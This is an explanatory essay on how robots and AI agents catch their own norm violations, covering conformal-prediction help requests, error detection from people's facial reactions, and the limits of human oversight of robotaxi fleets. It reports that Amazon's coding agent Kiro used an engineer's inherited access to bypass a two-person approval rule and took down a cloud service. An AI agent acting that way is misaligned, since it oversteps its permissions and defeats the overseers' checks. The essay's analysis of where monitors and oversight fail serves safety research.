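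An overall miss rate can make a monitor look more useful than it is. Suppose a robot meets 100 hazards and its planner avoids 80 of them unaided. If a monitor detects 71 of the 100, all 71 might be among the 80 that the planner already avoids, and the monitor would then catch none of the other 20. The planner and monitor are likely to catch some of the same hazards if they use the same camera or similar models. A monitor with a different view of the room may therefore add more than one with a longer list of norms. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that relevant facts about a scene helped a planner more than general norms did.

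An alarm also has to lead to the right response. The Cruise car detected a collision, but it responded by pulling over with the woman underneath. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger, rather than by their predictions alone.

### Asking for help when unsure

A robot that is unsure what to do could ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for determining when it should. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Since these probabilities can be misleading, the method uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from earlier cases in which people marked the right answer.

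Suppose there are nine earlier cases, and we want the robot to be right at least 80 per cent of the time. The model gave the right answers these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10.

Subtracting each probability from 1 gives a score for how badly the model did, and these scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. With *N* cases and an allowed error rate ε, the method ranks the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

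Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40, both options remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

The right answer is guaranteed to be among the surviving options at least 80 per cent of the time, on average over possible sets of earlier cases. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If people always choose correctly when the robot asks, its plan will be right at least 80 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 earlier cases and a stricter calculation, which gave them 99 per cent confidence that the guarantee held for the particular cases they had collected.

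In an office kitchen, a real robot had a target of choosing a correct plan in 85 per cent of trials. It did so in 87 per cent, asking for help in 67 per cent. When it never asked, it chose a correct plan in only 62 per cent. With GPT-3.5, a weaker planner in this test, the method still reached its target but asked for help in 86 per cent of trials.

KnowNo works well for ambiguous instructions, but a robot that unknowingly breaks a norm often has no doubt about what to do. If the planner gives 0.93 to carrying the box over the rug and 0.04 to going round it, KnowNo keeps only the route over the rug, so the robot doesn't ask. The guarantee allows some mistakes like this and doesn't limit where they occur. If 5 per cent of a robot's errands involve someone's private bedroom and it wrongly walks in every time, it can still be right on 85 per cent of its errands overall, and the guarantee will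 still hold.

If the planner lacks a norm, all its options may break that norm. A robot fetching a ball from a bedroom might ask whether to walk round the left or the right side of the bed. The owner might then say not to go in at all, but only because the robot happened to be unsure about its route and asked. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model gives it enough probability.

The people who label the correct answers can lack the same knowledge. If they work from a text description that doesn't mention the mud, they will probably mark the route over the rug as correct. More calibration would then make the robot more likely to take that route and ruin the rug. Ren and colleagues say their guarantee assumes a complete description of the objects in the scene and doesn't yet cover errors in perception. In Tallinn, a planner given the words "pedestrian light: green" would have had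 good reason to be confident.

### Breaking a norm on purpose

The vacuum robot that interrupted a phone call broke a norm knowingly. Another robot might interrupt the same call because its microphone failed to pick up the conversation. The person on the phone may be equally annoyed, but only the first robot has the information to report which norm it broke and what it was trying to prevent.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss machines that deliberately refuse commands, and exclude malfunctions. They argue that a machine should refuse only if it can justify the refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise, and that people should be able to override some refusals. Their paper opens with a driverless car that runs a stop sign and tells its passenger that "driving is optimized for efficiency". This answer gives a cause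 rather than a justification, and it does not show that the car had registered the sign.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a passenger who needs to get to hospital and orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. The researchers would allow this if the passenger understands that the turn will violate a norm and accepts liability for it. They would not let her override a refusal that protects people nearby, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

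These conditions work only if the taxi has detected the problem. If it misses the sign that forbids U-turns, it will turn as soon as she asks, before she has been warned or has accepted liability. If the taxi sees the sign but misses an approaching cyclist, it will treat the turn as illegal but safe, and let her override a refusal that should have been final.

A robot can also break a norm deliberately and be wrong to do so, for instance because an engineer has set a weight badly. But a deliberate violation can leave a record for engineers to search. If Waymo's cars had kept accounts like the vacuum robot's, a car that drove past a school bus to get out of its way might have logged that it had suspended its duty to stop. An engineer could then have searched the whole fleet for such entries without waiting for a school district's video. The search would have missed the car that passed a bus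 on 12 January, because a remote worker had told the car that the bus had no active signals, so the car would not have logged suspending a duty to stop.

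## Can a robot learn from people's reactions that it has done wrong?

If a robot with muddy wheels carries a box across a pale rug, its log may show a perfect delivery. But if the owner sees it happen, she will probably gasp, and a robot with a camera and a microphone could treat the gasp as a sign that it has done something wrong, without needing a variable for dirt or a rule about rugs.

*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), sorts errors by who recognises them: the one who made the error, other people, both, or nobody. Reactions can help a robot with errors that other people recognise and it does not. People also rely on each other to catch errors. In a diary study of everyday slips that the paper cites, someone else caught 15.6 per cent of the classifiable errors after the person who made them had missed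 them. The diaries could not include errors that nobody noticed, and a robot cannot learn about those from people's reactions either.

### From a frown to an alarm

An early detector by Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, illustrates most of the steps. Two cameras film a person's face. Three times a second, software measures the strength of 17 facial muscle movements, such as lowering the brow. A small neural network then classifies each set of measurements. "No error" counts as 0, and "error" counts as a value between 0.5 and 1, depending on the network's confidence. If *c<sub>t</sub>* is the value at time step *t*, the detector raises an alarm when the last 11 values, which cover 3.67 seconds, satisfy

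Σ *c<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 6.

At full confidence, reaching the threshold takes six steps, or two seconds of visible reaction, so a twitch does not set off the alarm. At a confidence barely above 0.5, all 11 steps add up to only about 5.5, which is below the threshold, so the detector does not go off however long the reaction lasts. The threshold therefore prevents some false alarms, but it also delays real ones and makes the detector miss faint reactions.

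To make a robot arm respond to people's reactions, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, connected it to a similar detector of facial reactions and used a language model to identify remarks that might be reactions to an error. If the system detected a possible reaction of either kind within three seconds of the arm moving, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said yes, the arm carried on and the facial reaction detector became less sensitive for a while. If the person said no, the robot apologised and started a recovery that the researchers had programmed in advance.

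A robot like this gains some awareness in the functional sense, but it cannot tell from a gasp whether the problem is the rug, the noise or the cat. It needs the person's answer to find that out.

### What the detectors catch in the laboratory

In the 2022 study, 23 people taught a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta and then watched it drop one. The researchers used data from 19 of them, testing the detector on each person after training it on the others. It caught every drop, with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds. It also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial, all because people reacted to something else the robot did, such as putting an object down correctly.

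The trials lasted just over a minute, so this comes to roughly 30 false alarms an hour. A robot that worked in front of people for an hour a day would raise about 200 a week. An owner who was used to the robot would probably react less often, but she might still switch the detector off.

The researchers left the other four participants out of the training. Two of them reacted whenever the robot picked something up, and the detector raised two false alarms per trial for them. The other two said afterwards that they had seen the robot drop the box, but their faces showed no reaction, and the detector missed both errors.

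The 2025 study had 28 participants. Half worked with a robot that used their reactions as well as their spoken reports, and half with one that used reports alone. In one task, participants built a bench from pipes the robot fetched. The robot failed to grasp one pipe and picked up a wrong one. In the other task, participants told the robot how to pack food and office supplies into separate boxes. It put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies, and at another point it stopped for seven seconds while holding earbuds.

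| | Building a bench | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, reports only | 11.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Average delay, reactions and reports | 9.0 s | 4.8 s |
| Noticed errors detected, reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Noticed errors detected, reactions and reports | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the combined system's detections that came from reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |

The system that used reactions detected errors about two seconds faster in both tasks, partly because its users reported them sooner. In the packing task, they reported errors after 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for the other group. Detections from their reactions took 5.4 seconds. A robot that sometimes asks how things are going seems to encourage people to speak up sooner.

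The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only errors that participants said they had observed, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported none. It therefore measures how well the system works with people who have noticed a problem, and it includes problems they reported aloud. Stiber and colleagues do not say how often the robot asked its question when nothing was wrong. They say participants took the needless questions well, but the session lasted only about 50 minutes, and people might be less patient after a month.

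This system also learned very little. It used the answers to its questions only to adjust the sensitivity of the face detector. When one participant explained that an item should have gone in the food box, the robot could not use the explanation the next time. Other systems do learn from reactions. Bremers and colleagues describe a software agent that learned to play a Mario game with the help of people's facial expressions. Using the same approach on a household robot would be risky, because a planner penalised for frowns will favour any plan that avoids them, including crossing the rug while the owner is in another room.

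### New people and busier places

The 2022 detector did worse when the researchers tested it on five new people, using a sorting task and mostly new kinds of error. It missed 4 of 15 errors, and the typical delay rose to almost six seconds. Training it on one trial from each person reduced the delay by 0.74 seconds.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, found a much larger benefit from knowing the person. Participants watched 30 short videos while wearing a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed their chin and cheeks from below. Ten videos showed robots failing, ten showed people failing, and ten were uneventful. The researchers analysed data from 25 people, after excluding five for problems such as large earrings that shook in front of the cameras.

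In 65.8 per cent of moments, the best model correctly identified whether a person outside its training data was reacting to a failure. An ordinary camera facing the viewer gave 60.6 per cent, and always answering "no failure" would have given about 58 per cent. When the researchers trained the model on 5 per cent of a person's own data, its accuracy on the rest rose to 84.7 per cent. They chose that 5 per cent at random, so the model may have trained on one moment of a reaction and been tested on the next. It might do less well with the same person's reaction to a new error. The study also measured accuracy moment by moment, so we can't infer from it how quickly a working robot would raise an alarm or how often it would raise a false one.

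A delivery robot mostly meets strangers, who won't be wearing neckbands. A household robot has a better chance of collecting enough data on each person.

People may take longer to react to a robot's errors outside the laboratory, where they have other things to look at. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and let people use it unsupervised. It served 49 people in 39 sessions and made 43 errors, some of which the researchers had programmed, such as brewing coffee without a cup under the machine. People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43. On average, they reacted 18.8 seconds after they could first have recognised the error, compared with half a second in the pasta study. The times varied enormously, so a few very slow reactions probably account for much of that average.

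The researchers coded the reactions by hand from the videos, and no detector was running in the hallway. A detector could have caught at most 42 out of 43, and it would also have had to tell those reactions apart from everything else people did.

| Behaviour | In response to errors (% of errors) | Outside errors (% of sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
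| Looking shocked | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |

The two columns count different things, but a smile is clearly poor evidence of an error. Shock and grimaces are much better, though a detector relying on them would have missed more than half of the errors. The most promising signal here is people helping the robot by hand, which was common after errors and never happened without one. This signal would not work for most violations, since a pedestrian can't help a robot that has already crossed on red.

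Groups commented informatively on 96 per cent of the errors they saw, while people alone did so for 15 per cent. But groups were also harder to understand in one respect, because they produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes for people alone. Some participants also objected to things the robot did on purpose, such as gripping a cup tightly to avoid dropping it.

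### Do people react to a broken norm?

Most of these errors were failures at a task. If a robot brings you the wrong pipe, you notice at once and have a reason to care. People may react differently to norm violations. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) analysed 201 videos and separated technical failures from *social norm violations*, in which the robot departs from the usual script of an interaction. People talked more when the robot violated a norm than when it had a technical failure. They also smiled, nodded and shook their heads less when they were alone with the robot. A microphone may therefore be more useful than a camera for detecting broken norms.

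Two later studies tried to detect such violations automatically. In one of them, *Head and Shoulders*, Trung, Giuliani and colleagues used people's head and shoulder movements while a Nao robot gave them instructions for building with Lego. Their best result was an AUC of 0.66, which means the detector would score a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen moment without one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector was less effective for norm violations than for technical failures, and with unfamiliar people. Some participants did not see the programmed violations as violations.

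In a thesis at the University of Lisbon, Loureiro reports a mean accuracy of 79.6 per cent in classifying a robot's errors by type. The robot had a "bad mood" in which it was rude to players and clumsily knocked down the blocks they had assembled. But the classifier also received information about the robot's own actions, which improved the results, so some of its accuracy may have come from that information rather than from people's reactions.

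The most discouraging evidence comes from *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025). Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face, which sometimes interrupted them, made irrelevant comments, or told them too much or too little. The researchers call these miscommunications, but they also break ordinary norms of conversation. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had said something wrong or inappropriate. They reported that it had in 27 per cent of exchanges.

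The best model had an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The same method reached 0.78 on short online clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise strong expressions. The researchers then showed 20 silent clips of the conversations to 17 human raters, who classified 56 per cent correctly on average, less than the 70 per cent they would have scored by calling every clip "no mistake".

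These participants pressed the button, so they had noticed the mistakes, but they mostly did not visibly react. The button may be partly responsible, because someone who can object by pressing it has less need to frown. The model and the raters also had no sound. Even so, the result suggests that a mild breach of manners can annoy someone without causing a reaction that a camera could detect, and many breaches of unwritten norms are this mild.

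### When nobody reacts

For a reaction to reveal a violation, somebody has to be there, notice it, mind it and show it, and the detector has to pick it up. Suppose half of a robot's violations have a witness, half of the witnesses notice and mind, 60 per cent of those show it, and the detector catches 73 per cent of what they show, as it did with new people in 2022. The detection probability is then

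*d* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 0.11,

or about nine violations on average, up to and including the first one detected. Apart from the last, these numbers are guesses. But a perfect detector would raise *d* only to 0.15, because most violations are lost at the earlier stages.

In the cases described earlier, the robot also has little or no reaction to learn from when it breaks the norm. Nobody reacts to a robot that crosses an empty street on red. In Tallinn, the people who fell were inside a bus, and a robot on the road in the dark had little chance of seeing their faces. The owner who finds mud in the evening may be furious, but by then the robot has been on its charger for hours. The 2025 system would ignore her expression because it discards any reaction that comes more than three seconds after the robot last moved, though it would still accept a spoken complaint.

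People can react before a robot has finished making a mistake. In the 2022 sorting task, they reacted on average just before the error was complete, because they could see the arm heading for the wrong bin. Someone who sees a robot turning towards a closed bedroom might also react early enough to stop it. But the detector still needs several seconds. The Cruise robotaxi moved off less than two seconds after it hit the woman, so even a detector as fast as the one in the pasta study could not have prevented that, and at best could have shortened the time she was dragged.

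Some people notice that a robot has done something wrong but hide their reaction. One participant in the 2025 study felt uncomfortable telling the robot about its mistake. Fear can also keep a person's face still. People froze in response to 14 per cent of the coffee robot's errors, and a detector that looks for facial movement could easily misclassify this as calm.

Reactions also change as people get used to a robot. About 43 per cent of the people who returned to the coffee robot stopped paying attention, for example by walking away or looking at their phones. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people fetched items with the help of a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies. As the cart failed repeatedly, they became less confused and more frustrated. A detector trained on first-time users' confusion might therefore miss the irritation of a nurse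 who has worked with the cart for a year.

The same expression can also mean different things in different cultures, according to Stiber and colleagues, though Bremers and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much facial reactions differ. None of the studies described here trained a detector in one culture and tested it in another. Bremers and colleagues advise treating a reaction as something that tends to accompany errors, without inferring a particular emotion from it. This helps with a yawn or a sneeze, but how often a reaction accompanies errors could still differ between countries.

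### The cost of watching faces

A robot that watches for reactions has to record people, including those who have nothing to do with it. The coffee robot's designers put up signs explaining the recording, marked the recorded area with tape on the floor, and got users' consent on a touch screen. The camera that detected people approaching stored no video. A delivery robot travelling along a pavement cannot tape off the area it records or get consent from everyone it passes.

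Better accuracy also makes the privacy problem worse. The neckband model improved so much because it had data on how each person reacted. A household robot using this approach would need to identify each family member and keep a record of their expressions. Parreira and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the technology.

In some places, monitoring people's reactions would itself break a norm. If a vacuum robot rolls into the bathroom while someone is showering, a shriek would be strong evidence that it should leave, but the robot could detect the shriek only if its microphone were on in the bathroom.

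Asking people for feedback is less intrusive than filming their faces. Janssens and colleagues suggest that designers prompt people for feedback where they need it. One participant in the 2025 study had not planned to report an error, because they doubted that the robot could fix it, but did so when the robot asked whether everything was going well. A robot could ask the same question after every job, although only someone who had seen what it did could give a useful answer.

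## Can human overseers notice what the robot does not?

A robot that asks its owner whether a job went well gets a useful answer only if the owner saw the job. A company with thousands of robots can pay people to look, but whether they catch violations that the robots don't notice depends on what prompts them to look. Someone who checks on a robot unprompted may see a red light that it misread. If overseers look only when the robot calls, they will miss the light unless the robot has already registered that something is odd.

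### What prompts a person to look

The table compares the forms of oversight introduced at the start, with help on request as a separate form.

| Form of oversight | What prompts a person to look | Must the robot notice first? | Can the person prevent the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The robot reaches a step on a fixed list | No | Yes |
| Live watching | Watching is the person's job | No | Sometimes |
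| Help on request | The robot asks | Yes | Only if it asks before acting |
| Later review | A random draw, a complaint or a flag from the robot | Only if the robot picks what to review | No |

Suppose a delivery robot needs a person's approval before it enters any road. It stops at the kerb even when its software mistakes a red light for green, so the person has a chance to catch the error. But if she gets only a message such as "Light green, ready to cross", she will probably approve the crossing. She needs to see the camera image as well as the robot's description of it.

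Approval also works only if the machine cannot act without it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's software agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took down one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

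Overseers who help only on request cannot prevent a violation when the robot is confidently wrong, because it has no reason to ask. They can still help afterwards if the violation causes something the robot detects. The Tallinn robot contacted its office after the collision, though probably because of the impact rather than the red light.

Whether later review finds violations that the robot did not notice depends on how the company chooses the recordings. A reviewer who picks trips at random will sometimes pick one with such a violation. A reviewer who looks only at trips that the robots flagged will find one only if something else on that trip caused the flag.

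### How companies supervised their fleets in 2026

Driverless vehicles on American roads now usually get human help by requesting it. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its specialists give a truck information or advice when it requests support. Motional, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox described much the same arrangement for their cars.

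Waymo said most explicitly that its agents do not monitor vehicles "with the expectation to identify when intervention is needed". A car sends a question, and an agent answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Waymo says its cars also send questions when they could confidently proceed but more context might help. More cases reach a person this way, but the car still has to detect that the situation is ambiguous. Tesla's operators cannot choose which cars to check, because they connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

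The remote staff can see a good deal once a session starts. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's software detects, and can see its planned next move. Motional's staff get data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. Most remote staff can only approve a plan, answer a question or suggest a path, and the car's software determines whether to follow the suggestion. Tesla's operators can also drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

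All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* questions this claim, citing a Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A car can reject advice only if the advice conflicts with something the car has detected. A car that has missed the bus's signals, or cannot tell what they are, has little basis for overruling a person who says they are off. The worker was in Michigan, so a foreign driving licence is an unlikely explanation for the error, though the senator's office asks whether the worker held an American one because about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and need only a local licence.

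Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade press report. The same report gives 20 for Pony.ai and 40 for WeRide, both Chinese companies. WeRide had reported 10 a year earlier, and in Saudi Arabia it still has one operator for every three cars. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

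These ratios include cars that are parked or charging. Waymo says that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, which is about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they average 20 mph while driving, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each agent.

Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they handle those situations correctly, because a car also makes no request when it fails to detect its own violation. If an update made the cars worse at recognising school buses, they might well send fewer requests about school buses, and Waymo could then manage with fewer agents.

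None of the companies would tell the senator how often people step in. That rate would show how much the vehicles depend on people, but a low rate could mean either that there were few problems or that few were noticed. It would be more informative to know how often the car had asked for help before a known violation. If police, passengers and school districts had reported 50 violations and the car had asked for help before only 5, help on request could have prevented at most 10 per cent of them.

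Remote staff can also help improve the software, but mainly in situations where it already requests help. In 2022, about 90 per cent of remote sessions at Motional concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. Motional says that paths reviewed by its staff can become training data. That data will therefore include examples of getting past a skip when a car detects that it is stuck, but nothing from a car that drives too fast past a school without registering a problem.

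A system that relies on cars to request help also has trouble when many send requests at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stood motionless at junctions even though they had detected that they needed help. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that a spike in requests had overwhelmed the remote assistance system.

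Companies that run delivery robots publish less. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* found no public figure for how often Serve's pavement robots need help or how many robots each supervisor covers. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reports that Coco's new model runs autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers. The robot can also use streets and cycle lanes at up to 13 mph, so the company is reducing human involvement while letting the robot go faster.

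Starship's robots do not each have a human monitor, Aaviksoo told ERR, because constant watching would be neither possible nor economical. For example, if a monitor costs 20 euros an hour and a robot makes two deliveries in that time, monitoring adds 10 euros to each delivery, which could be more than the groceries are worth.

### One operator and twenty robots

A cheaper arrangement is for one person to watch several robots. Suppose an operator divides her attention equally among 20 robots and recognises 80 per cent of the violations that happen while she is looking at the right one. The chance that she notices a given violation is

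*d* = (1/20) × 0.8 = 0.04.

By the earlier calculation, a repeated fault then causes 1/0.04 = 25 violations on average, up to and including the first one noticed.

The table applies the same assumptions to the published ratios. It shows what would happen if each operator watched her full share of vehicles, though most of these companies do not claim that their operators do this.

| Vehicles per person | Where this ratio occurs | Violations noticed | Average number up to the first noticed |
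|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A watcher for every vehicle | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3 | WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 27% | 4 |
| 10 | WeRide a year earlier | 8% | 12.5 |
| 20 | Pony.ai | 4% | 25 |
| 40 | WeRide in 2025 | 2% | 50 |
| 43 | Waymo | 1.9% | 54 |

The figure of 4 per cent applies to violations that are over in an instant. Suppose the operator looks at each of 20 robots for 3 seconds once a minute. If a violation stays visible for 9 seconds, the chance that she is looking during some part of it is (9 + 3)/60, or 20 per cent. Multiplying by 0.8 gives *d* = 0.16, so she would notice about one violation in six. She would have many chances to see mud on a rug, which stays visible for hours, but she could not see that a robot had run a red light once it had crossed.

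An overseer who sees only the end of a violation can report it but not stop it. Remote oversight adds a further delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that transmission takes 300 milliseconds from Motional's cars to its staff and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. At 30 mph, a car travels about 5 metres in those 380 milliseconds, not counting the person's reaction time. The companies point out that their staff don't have to prevent collisions, because the car's software does that. This is a good answer for hazards the car detects, but remote staff are unlikely to stop a fast car from hitting something it has missed.

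### Why people miss what they are watching for

A person who watches machines that rarely fail is unlikely to go on recognising 80 per cent of violations. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in process plants and on flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around the 1940s. They found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. If the operator with 20 robots recognises only 40 per cent of violations after that, *d* falls to 0.02 and the expected number doubles to 50.

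Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring. A robot that requests help when it detects a problem follows this advice, and its request has the advantage of showing the worker where to look. She then asked who would notice if the alarm wasn't working properly. This is the problem when a robotaxi breaks a norm without knowing it, because it doesn't request help. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings, but she observed that people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

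Her central irony concerns skill. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets little practice in normal running but has to take over when something unusual happens. A remote worker who has not driven for months may still know the traffic rules but have become slower at judging a busy junction.

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that human oversight can fail even under favourable conditions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had only one car to watch, no transmission delay, and a brake pedal under her foot.

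The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. It also did not account for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

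The operator of Uber's test car had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It also rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

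One crash cannot show how often such operators stop paying attention, and the NTSB investigated this one because somebody died. Its finding supports live monitoring in principle, since an attentive person could have made up for what the software missed. But the company needed a way to find out whether its operator was attentive, and it could not learn this from uneventful trips, because trips with an inattentive operator are usually uneventful too.

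Software agents create a similar problem for people who approve their actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers sometimes trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assume that code is right because it passes the tests. An operator who has to approve every crossing by a delivery robot could also stop paying close attention. If the light is green at 999 of 1,000 crossings, an operator who always clicks "yes" will seem excellent until the one crossing where the light is not green.

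Much of this evidence comes from people who write code or use chatbots, and some of it is self-reported. Checking the colour of a light is simpler than checking a program, so the effects may be smaller for people who oversee robots. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate interruptions to keep overseers thinking, and that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice in the skills they supervise. Some robotaxi companies already do part of this. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, which would be worrying if they had to watch continuously but is less so because they wait for requests.

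Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents in which deployed agents harmed the people who used or encountered them. They sorted the failures into 12 types, and every type occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked mostly alone. In some of the more autonomous cases, supervision had lapsed while the system still seemed to perform as expected. More frequent human involvement therefore doesn't rule out any of these types of failure, though it may make some rarer or easier to undo. The size of that effect can't be estimated from these incidents, because nobody files a report when an overseer catches a mistake in time.

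In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets bail. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by creating the expectation that someone will catch the errors. The policies can also shift blame from the institution to the person overseeing the algorithm.

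Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it. His examples concern advice about individual people, and judging a defendant is harder than judging whether a robot ran a red light. But his demand for evidence applies equally to robots. A company that says a person oversees its fleet should be able to say how many violations that person notices. Airports measure something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners find.

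### Checking recordings and counting what everyone missed

Reviewing footage later avoids some of these difficulties, because an auditor can pause, go back and take a break without missing anything. Suppose she reviews a random 5 per cent of the footage and recognises 80 per cent of the violations in it. Her detection probability is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, the same as for the operator with 20 robots. Unlike the auditor, the operator also has a small chance of stopping a violation.

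But the auditor can choose what to watch. If robots spend 5 per cent of their time on road crossings, she can review every crossing in the same number of hours, and *d* for red lights rises to 0.8. Software can select the clips from the robot's position on a map, so the selection doesn't depend on whether the robot read the light correctly. A live operator's screen could also switch to whichever robot is crossing, though with 20 independent robots, two or more would be crossing at once about a quarter of the time. Both methods would miss a robot that blocked a wheelchair halfway down the street, so some of the review should stay random.

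The reviews described to the senator mostly cover remote assistance. Tesla audits a selection of its help requests, May Mobility searches its database of remote interactions for sessions that staff could have handled better, and Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance software. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including its training. These checks can improve how staff respond to a car's request for help, but they would not find a violation on a trip without a request.

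The companies were answering questions about remote assistance, so they may examine other trips without mentioning it in their letters. Waymo, for example, found its first known school-bus event through field monitoring. The public record doesn't show how many ordinary trips anyone checks or what they find.

Independent sensors can detect things while a robot acts, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The cameras on Austin's school buses are one example. Another is the factory emergency braking system on the Uber car, a Volvo. Uber disabled that system while its own software was driving to keep the two from interfering with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own car, so the results deserve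 some caution, but they suggest that a simpler detector could have succeeded where both the sophisticated software and the human watcher failed.

A second person looking through the robot's own cameras is only partly independent of the robot. She may interpret a blurred shape better than the software does, but she can't see behind a parked van if the cameras can't. A camera on the traffic light pole would show the robot, the van and the colour of the light.

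Members of the public can report violations too, though their reports cover only part of what happens. Wang and colleagues drew on two public collections of AI incidents. In a sample of entries with "agent" in the title, one collection had 20 incidents and the other 16, but only 6 were in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If the two collections gathered incidents independently, the estimated total is

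20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53.

The two collections together list 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are likely to end up in both collections and dull ones in neither.

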